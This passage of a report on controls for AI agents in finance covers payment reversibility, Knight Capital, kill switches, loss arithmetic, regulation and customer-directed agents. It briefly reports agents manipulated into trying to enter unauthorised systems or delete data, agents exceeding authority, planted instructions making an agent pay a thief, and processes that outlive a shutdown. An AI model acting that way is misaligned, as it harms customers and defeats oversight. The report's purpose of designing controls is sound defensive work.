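Bithumb began blocking trading and withdrawals on the affected accounts about 35 minutes after the payout and finished five minutes later, according to Bloomingbit's *Bithumb*. It recovered 618,212 of the coins, or 99.7%, which were still in its customers' accounts.

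Customers had already sold the other 1,788 Bitcoin. Bithumb soon recovered most of the proceeds, but about 13 billion won was still missing early the next morning. Financial News' *Bithumb mobilizes to recover mistakenly paid Bitcoin* (2026) reports that customers had withdrawn about 3 billion of this to their bank accounts and apparently spent the rest on other cryptocurrencies. Staff had to contact these customers one by one to ask for the money back, and the company considered suing those who refused.

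A delay before customers could use the prizes might have avoided all of this. But a delay helps only if it is longer than the firm takes to find the error, so a one-hour hold does little for a firm that reconciles once a day. Delaying an invoice payment often has no downside if it still arrives on time. Meridian could prepare the Northstar payment on 10 November, check it against other records over the next few days and send it on the 16th, a day before it is due.

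Other actions are harder to undo than a ledger entry.

| Action | How the firm can correct it | What it may still lose or owe |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in its own ledger | Reverse the entry | Whatever the customer has already spent or withdrawn |
| Wire transfer | Ask the receiving bank to return the money | Possibly the whole amount |
| Filled trade | Make the opposite trade at the current price | The price difference and trading costs |
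| Refused loan | Reopen the application and make an offer | The cost of the delay to the applicant |

Under the US rules for wire transfers, as they appear in the *Maine Revised Statutes*, a sender can cancel a payment that a bank has accepted only if that bank agrees or the payment system's rules allow it. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment, the sender also needs a recognised reason, such as a duplicate payment or an unauthorised order.

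The sending bank can send a return request message, but the message itself carries no value, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Service*, so no money comes back unless the other bank acts on it. Instant payments are final and irrevocable, with no guarantee of recovery if the account number was wrong, according to Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account*. The risk of a misread account number therefore justifies a longer delay before an instant payment than before most other actions.

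Once a mistaken trade has filled, the firm usually has to reverse it with an opposite trade. Suppose an agent buys 10,000 shares at $20 instead of 1,000, and the price is $19.60 when the firm sells the extra 9,000. The error costs $3,600 plus fees. A price rise could have produced a profit instead, but a large sale tends to push the price down, so larger errors are more likely to lose money.

When a loan is wrongly refused, the decision is easy to reverse but the error is hard to detect, because no money has moved and no balance is wrong. The bank may depend on the applicant to complain. The FSB lists appeals against AI-enabled loan refusals as a form of human oversight, but an applicant can't easily challenge a letter that gives only "insufficient income" as the reason. If the letter shows that the bank used an annual income of €3,000, an applicant who earns that much each month will see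 the mistake. By then, the applicant may have borrowed €4,000 elsewhere for a year at 12% instead of 7%. A new offer from the bank does not repay the extra interest of about €200.

Errors can also harm people who had nothing to do with the original transaction. When Bithumb's prizewinners sold their coins, the price on the exchange fell, and other customers sold at the lower price. Financial News (2026) reported that the company promised those customers 110% of the difference. Lee (2026), in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*, puts the eventual compensation at about 2.5 billion won. Lee also found that exchanges define incidents differently. Bithumb counted a system failure only when all its users had trouble with core services for at least ten minutes. A definition like that would exclude a misreading that caused one borrower to lose a loan.

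After one complaint, a firm has to find everyone else affected by the same error. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, gives the example of a wrong payment that several agents approved, each doing a small part of the work. Scattered logs can make it hard to tell which agent caused the error. If the firm stores the document, the value read and the software version with every payment, it can at least find all the invoices that the faulty version read.

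### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, the American broker mentioned earlier as a source of test scenarios, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 45 minutes in August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives an unusually detailed account of how alerts and shutdown can fail. Knight's software was conventional, so the case offers little evidence about how AI misreads inputs.

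Knight used a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held code called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, but the new software reused the switch that had once turned it on. Power Peg had originally used a count of the shares it bought or sold to determine when to stop. A change in 2005 had disabled this count, and nobody had retested the code.

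At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on them. An alert should have a named recipient and a deadline, and missing the deadline should trigger an automatic stop.

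When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. The server sent out millions of orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have exposed the fault, but Knight had no such control. A company can similarly compare the invoices it receives with the payments it sends. This would catch an agent that pays the same invoice repeatedly, but not one that pays each invoice once in the wrong amount.

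Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the limit to the software that placed orders, so trading continued. The main risk monitor did not display the limits or produce automatic alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Staff could see that something was wrong, but they could not quickly trace the positions because the account combined them from several sources.

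Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. While trying to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so further orders activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight ended up with an unwanted net long position of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and an unwanted net short position of about $3.15 billion in others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

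Knight had a smaller warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the automated quotes lost the firm nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The equivalent mistake after an AI misreads yen as dollars would be to add a rule for yen without checking how the AI handles other currencies.

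### Shutting down part or all of the system

After an error, a firm can sometimes restrict an agent instead of turning it off completely. The FSB uses the term "kill switch" for anything from complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation. If an agent misreads one supplier's new layout, the firm can send that supplier's invoices to staff and let the agent handle the rest. If the cause is unclear, the firm might let the agent continue reading invoices but block it from paying them.

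Staff have to be able to take over the AI's work. Reading 10,000 invoices a day at four minutes each would take about 667 hours, which few firms could supply at short notice. Reading 300 invoices from the affected supplier would take 20 hours. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reports that banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews in case they have to shut down an agent.

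A full shutdown is still the right response if the agent may be acting outside its limits or nobody knows how far the error has spread. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises firms to be able to halt agents immediately, if necessary by cutting their access to the network and the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Closing the agent's window may not be enough, because the agent may have started other processes. Some banks are therefore reviewing whether their kill switches can identify those processes too.

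Software should trigger the fastest stops. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. People should also be able to stop an agent without first proving what is wrong. For example, if an unnecessary one-hour pause costs €200 and an hour of a spreading fault costs €20,000, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 1%. A payments clerk who notices something odd should therefore have the authority to pause the agent, but only someone who understands the cause should restart it. The FSB suggests having staff who did not help build a system monitor it once it is live, and the same people may be better placed to decide whether to restart it.

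Stopping the agent does not stop the instructions it has already sent. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that if the agent has sent a payment to another system, the firm must find out whether that payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Staff should freeze the payment queue as well as the agent, then check every payment since the last time the records agreed. They also need their own credentials for cancelling payments. New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, in the text in force until June 2026, made a cancellation ineffective unless it passed any agreed security procedure or the bank accepted it anyway. A firm that has revoked its only working credentials could have trouble passing that procedure.

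Restarting an agent has risks, as the Lobstar Wilde transfer showed. The agent had forgotten its earlier balance but seemed normal because, pashpashpash explains, the files describing its personality and tools had loaded automatically from disk. After a restart, a payment agent should get its balances and unfinished payments from the bank and the ledger, not from its old conversations. Returning to an earlier software version also needs a test first, as Knight's attempted repair shows.

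### Calculating the residual loss

The hypothetical process reads 10,000 invoices a day and misreads 0.5% of them, or 50. Automatic checks flag 80% of the misread invoices, which is 40, along with 3% of the correct ones, about 299. Reviewers look at all 339 and catch 70% of the 40 misreadings, or 28. They miss 12, and another 10 never reach them, so the firm makes 22 wrong payments. If each wrong payment loses €1,500, the firm loses €33,000 a day before any recovery.

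In general, the loss is

N × m × (1 − d × q) × L,

where N is the number of invoices, m the misreading rate, d the share of misreadings that the checks flag, q the share of flagged misreadings that reviewers catch, and L the loss per wrong payment.

This process stops an error only if the checks flag the invoice and the reviewer then recognises the error. The checks miss 20% of errors and reviewers miss 30% of those flagged, so 44% get through. If either control could stop a payment without the other, only 6% would get through (30% of the 20% the checks miss).

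The reviews take about 23 hours a day at four minutes each, but they are worth the cost. At €4 per review, as in the escalation example, the firm spends about €1,350 a day to prevent losses of €42,000.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Wrong payments a day | Loss a day | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | €33,000 | 23 |
| The system misreads 0.25% of invoices, not 0.5% | 11 | €16,500 | 21 |
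| Reviewers catch 85% of flagged misreadings, not 70% | 16 | €24,000 | 23 |
| Checks flag 90% of misreadings, not 80% | 18.5 | €27,750 | 23 |
| Checks flag 1.5% of correct invoices, not 3% | 22 | €33,000 | 13 |
| The firm recovers 60% of the money | 22 | €13,200 | 23 |

Halving the number of misreadings saves more than halving the errors that either control misses. Better reviewers also help more than better checks, because reviewers would still miss 30% of the extra errors that better checks flag. Fewer false alarms would not directly reduce losses from wrong payments, but they would give reviewers about seven minutes per case instead of four, which might improve their catch rate. Recovery reduces the loss most here, but a firm that pays by instant transfer shouldn't count on getting back 60%, and the figure leaves out the cost of chasing the money.

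These results assume that reviewers do equally well on every flagged misreading. In practice, they may miss the same errors as the checks. Suppose that in 10 of the 40 cases the checks flag the wrong field, such as a new bank account when the real error is in the amount. If reviewers look only at the account, they will miss all 10. They still catch 70% of the other 30, or 21, but the firm now makes 29 wrong payments and loses €43,500 a day, almost a third more than before.

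The loss depends partly on whether a later control misses the same invoices as the original checks. This overlap doesn't matter for the reviewer, who never sees an invoice that the checks don't flag. Suppose the firm holds payments overnight while a different program rereads all the invoices and, like the original checks, misses 10 of the 50 misreadings. If its misses are independent of the earlier ones, it catches 80% of the 22 wrong payments and reduces the daily loss to €6,600. If it misses the same 10 invoices as the checks, perhaps because both rely on an order file that contains the same mistake, the daily loss is €15,000.

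Errors can also occur together. If a software update makes the system misread all 400 invoices with a certain layout, and no check catches the error, a single day could cost €600,000. The average of €33,000 doesn't reflect this risk, so the firm should set its payment caps and shutdown triggers with such a day in mind.

A firm can find out how much its controls overlap by sending planted errors through the whole process, instead of testing each control separately and multiplying the results. At the rates in the original example, about 44 of 100 planted misreadings should get through. If 58 do, the controls probably share a weakness, and the best way to find it is to examine the misreadings that got through.

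## What regulators expect and what firms report

Most of the controls described so far are voluntary. Binding rules cover trading and consumer credit, but they usually don't set exact figures. Most of what regulators have published about AI agents is guidance.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The FSB's June 2026 draft listed 12 non-binding practices for firms to choose from. The FSB did not intend them as an international standard, and it expects smaller firms and low-risk uses to need only some of them.

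For agents that carry out transactions, the draft suggested human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, a person between the agent and the payment system, and a record of every transaction. It did not specify the value, so banks could set very different thresholds and still claim to follow the draft. The FSB also advised firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends.

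The final version of 15 October 2026 is firmer about agents than the draft. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, it says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and should oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. Unlike the draft's value threshold, such a trigger can catch a change to Northstar's bank details, but each firm still decides what counts as risky.

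The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms adapt their staff procedures to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text warns instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A good record is therefore a weaker reason to raise an agent's limits than to raise a clerk's. A clerk who has handled 1,000 invoices correctly would probably question a bill for 7 million rupees from a supplier that normally charges 70,000, but an agent with the same record might pay it.

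DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) includes a case study that shows why firms should test agents' limits as well as write them down. In tests at a large life insurer, people could manipulate agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

The practices are voluntary, but the law firm Skadden, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects them to influence how national supervisors judge firms.

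### Binding rules on credit and trading

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers must test these systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and design them so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Lenders must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require a person to approve each loan, and it sets no minimum accuracy. An AI agent that only pays company invoices would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

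These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so older guides to the Act may give lenders the wrong deadline.

EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person, including decisions about loans. Where the law allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee issue the refusal after reading the score.

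For a misread loan application, this right works mainly as a detective control, because the applicant can use it only after the refusal.

Trading rules are more precise about limits. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders automatically if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if their price or size suggests an error. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year. The rule applies whether a person or an AI agent wrote the order. The SEC enforced it against Knight Capital after the 2012 accident.

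The rule does not cap what a customer can lose on a trade. The unprotected put option described earlier could lose $9,900, but the order would pass if the customer had enough credit and the order's price and size looked normal.

European and British rules on algorithmic trading also require testing before release, limits on order value and volume, and a way to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Firms largely choose the size of these limits themselves. Citigroup's London desk, for example, had set its hard block on single orders far too high to prevent the 2022 accident.

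The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, warned in its annual oversight report of December 2025 that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their authority. It suggested that brokers track agents' actions, restrict what they can do and decide where a person should step in. The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's existing supervision rules still apply to brokers that use agents.

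### Guidance for banks

American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. The new version covers testing, monitoring and independent validation, but excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly. It therefore applies to a statistical credit score but not to a language model that reads the applicant's pay slips. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adds that the guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets and that failing to follow it will not by itself draw criticism.

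Banks still have duties outside the guidance. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that regulators can criticise weak risk management when it leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the OCC and two other US agencies have asked banks what limits they place on agents, how they approve and audit agents' actions, and how they would shut an agent down. The article relies on unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment.

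On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says examiners may look more closely at payment agents, real-time credit decisions and systems that release payments held for suspected fraud. Examiners can weigh factors such as whether an action is reversible and how much freedom the system has. By this standard, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

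The OCC's framework describes four levels of risk but does not assign fixed controls to any of them. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it covers human approval, limits on permissions, tests of the controls themselves, and procedures to suspend a system or reverse its actions. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do. A bank with a poor payment cap would not violate the framework, but examiners now have a reason to ask about the cap.

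British regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. These rules make named senior managers accountable for their part of the business and require firms to try to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If a larger bank uses its own models to calculate capital, the Prudential Regulation Authority also expects it to validate and monitor its models independently. None of these requirements specifies which payments a person must approve.

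In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI guidelines for all financial institutions it regulates. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses, rate each by its impact, complexity and the firm's reliance on it, and match testing and human oversight to the rating. Such guidelines are not law, but the authority can consider a firm's compliance when assessing its risk. The proposal is separate from SAFR, the industry checkpoint design described earlier.

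| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Testing | Limits or stop points | Human sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB practices | No | Yes; the firm sets the thresholds | Suggested for agents | At triggers the firm chooses |
| EU AI Act, for personal credit scoring | Yes, once the duties apply | Yes, against measures set in advance | A person must be able to stop the system | Oversight, without approval of every loan |
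| EU data protection law | Yes | No specific test | None specified | Human intervention on request |
| EU and British trading rules | Yes | Yes, before release | Order limits and a kill switch | Not for each order |
| US market access rule | Yes | Regular review of the controls | Automatic limits before each trade | Not for each order |
| US model risk guidance | No | Yes, but not for generative or agentic AI | Left to the bank | Left to the bank |
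| OCC examiner framework | No new duties | Examiners may ask about it | Examiners may ask about them | Examiners may ask about it |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | No | In proportion to risk | In proportion to risk | In proportion to risk |

### What firms say they have in place

Surveys give a better picture of how many firms use AI than of how well they control it. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial-sector respondents reported "active agentic adoption", according to TechCentral (2026). That figure includes 29% that were only running pilots, leaving 23% that had gone further. TechCentral doesn't give the number of respondents.

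Reported AI use varies widely with the wording of the question. PYMNTS found that 95% of large financial firms had widely deployed or embedded newer AI tools in their data and technology processes. Those tools could include a programming assistant, which poses little direct risk to a supplier's payment. The figure was 25% for coordinating the connections between software systems, which is closer to what a payment agent does.

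An older survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published in November 2024 before agents were common, covered autonomy in more detail. The 118 firms surveyed said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. They described many of the rest as designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous decisions. These answers reflect how firms intended the systems to work, so a system could fit the description even if its reviewers approved every case with almost no scrutiny.

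Two firms can truthfully report the same control and get very different results. A team that glances at every payment and a team that carefully checks the riskiest ones would both answer "yes" to a question about human approval. A survey would be more useful if it recorded how many errors were planted to test reviewers, how many the reviewers caught, and when the firm last ran the test.

Regulators sometimes examine firms' AI use themselves. For a report in October 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission examined 624 AI uses at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and advisers. It found that nearly half of the firms had no policies on consumer fairness or bias, and warned that some were adopting AI faster than they were updating their governance. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, but the regulator reviewed policies and procedures and did not measure how many misreadings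 the firms caught.

The most detailed examinations of firms' controls tend to come after an accident. Before May 2022, Citigroup could have reported in a survey that its London desk had hard blocks, pop-up warnings and staff watching for unusual orders. Regulators later found how each of these had failed. But their investigations covered only one firm, chosen because of a costly accident, so they can't show how common such weaknesses are.

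### When a customer's own agent makes the mistake

A bank can test its own agents, but customers have begun letting outside agents log in to their accounts. In autumn 2026, soon after Meta launched an assistant called Muse, several large American banks decided either to block these agents or to make customers responsible for them.

National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab moved in October to block outside agents. That month, Wells Fargo instead changed its terms, effective 24 November, to allow agents at the customer's own risk and treat every transaction they start as authorised. All four firms still let customers share read-only data through approved connections. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports that Bank of America is also restricting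 agents and wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

A firm's success at blocking unauthorised agents is hard to verify. Schwab's chief executive said that 10 to 20 times a week the firm stops such agents from moving clients' money. But an agent that logs in with a customer's password can look just like the customer, so Schwab's figure leaves out any agents that the firm failed to recognise.

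In November, banks began warning customers about losses from AI mistakes. Ally Bank told customers by email that AI services could misunderstand instructions and cause significant losses, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). Citigroup warned that customers could be liable for an assistant's errors. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* adds that customers who use Citigroup's own AI tools don't take on this extra liability.

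If a customer asks an outside agent to pay an electricity bill of $182.40, and the agent drops the decimal point and sends $18,240, the bank's terms treat the payment as authorised. Federal law may not treat it that way, and a contract can't take away rights that the law gives consumers.

Those rights depend on whether a payment was authorised. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that federal law typically caps a customer's liability for unauthorised transactions at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards and other electronic transfers, if the customer gives adequate notice. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, generally does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave someone the means to make it, even if that person exceeds the customer's instructions. If you lend your card and code to a cousin to withdraw $50, and the cousin takes $500, you normally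 bear the loss. You stop being liable for later withdrawals once you tell the bank that your cousin no longer has permission.

Courts have yet to settle how this applies to AI agents, but the comparison suggests the following results.

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| A thief steals a password and empties the account | The bank, above the customer's capped share, if the customer reports it in time |
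| The customer's agent misreads the bill and overpays | The customer, unless the recipient returns the money |
| Planted text makes the customer's agent pay a thief | Unclear; the customer gave the agent access but never agreed to pay the thief |
| The bank's own agent misreads the customer's instruction | The bank, if the payment counts as an incorrect transfer |

The banks' new terms therefore matter most in the third case, because they can't remove the customer's protection in the first and mostly repeat what is probably already law in the second. Regulation E covers only consumer accounts, so a company whose agent overpaid a supplier would have to rely on its contract and general payment law.

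Proving what the customer wanted is a separate problem. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. In the electricity bill example, the bank sees a request for $18,240 and has no record of the $182.40 figure. For card purchases, the issuer can often pass the loss to the merchant unless the merchant can show proper authorisation, which is difficult if an agent placed the order. Sending a signed record of the customer's limit with the payment would help in both cases.

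Better access rules could produce such a record. If agents had to connect through a separate channel instead of using the customer's password, the bank could give each agent its own spending limit and switch it off individually. A federal rule might establish this channel, but a court has blocked enforcement of the 2024 version, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent a revised proposal for government review in August 2026.

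Banks have both commercial and safety reasons to keep AI agents out of customers' accounts. An agent could automatically move idle cash to an account that pays more interest. The Paypers cites an economist's estimate that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. The danger to customers is also real. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argues that a single planted instruction could let a thief empty an account, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

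The government has not said who should pay. Rebekah Jurata, the nominee in FedScoop's title, told senators that many questions were unanswered. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that AI developers should be liable for what they build, which could shift some losses to companies such as Meta. *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that lawyers expect the courts to take up the issue.

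### The argument over detailed rules

One argument against detailed rules is that the technology changes quickly. A rule written for software that extracts invoice fields might make little sense for an agent that negotiates with the supplier. Banks also differ, and the OCC warns that what works at one may fail at another. A €5,000 cap might suit a small firm's purchases but stop nearly every payment at a shipbuilder.

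A badly chosen rule can weaken a control. If regulators required human approval for every payment, reviewers might have so little time for each one that they caught fewer errors than before. Rules can also discourage useful trials. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has asked how its examiners can tell controlled experiments from unsafe ones, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The FSB says firms that avoid AI may become worse at detecting cyberattacks.

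Critics reply that principles leave banks to judge their own controls, so a weak one may go unnoticed until the bank loses money. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent much of 2026 leaving AI agents out of their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports Senator Elizabeth Warren's warning that recent policies making it harder for examiners to criticise banks could obstruct oversight of AI risks. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised regulators in January 2026 for waiting to see what happens.

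In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) supports flexibility and accepts that regulators find definitive guidance impractical at the current pace of change, but argues that banks have to confront the risks without waiting for instructions.

As critics say, outsiders cannot easily check whether a firm meets a principle such as "effective human oversight". A precise rule can also fail if it requires only that a control exist. Citigroup would have satisfied such a rule with its $2 billion block on single orders, which proved inadequate. The market access rule is a better model. It lets the broker set the size of the limit, but requires that the limit work automatically, that the broker alone control it and that a named executive be responsible for it. Regulators could apply the same approach to payment agents and also require firms to report what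 share of planted errors their controls caught. Banks could then choose their own caps and reviewers, but an examiner would see a catch rate of 30% before a customer or supplier lost money.
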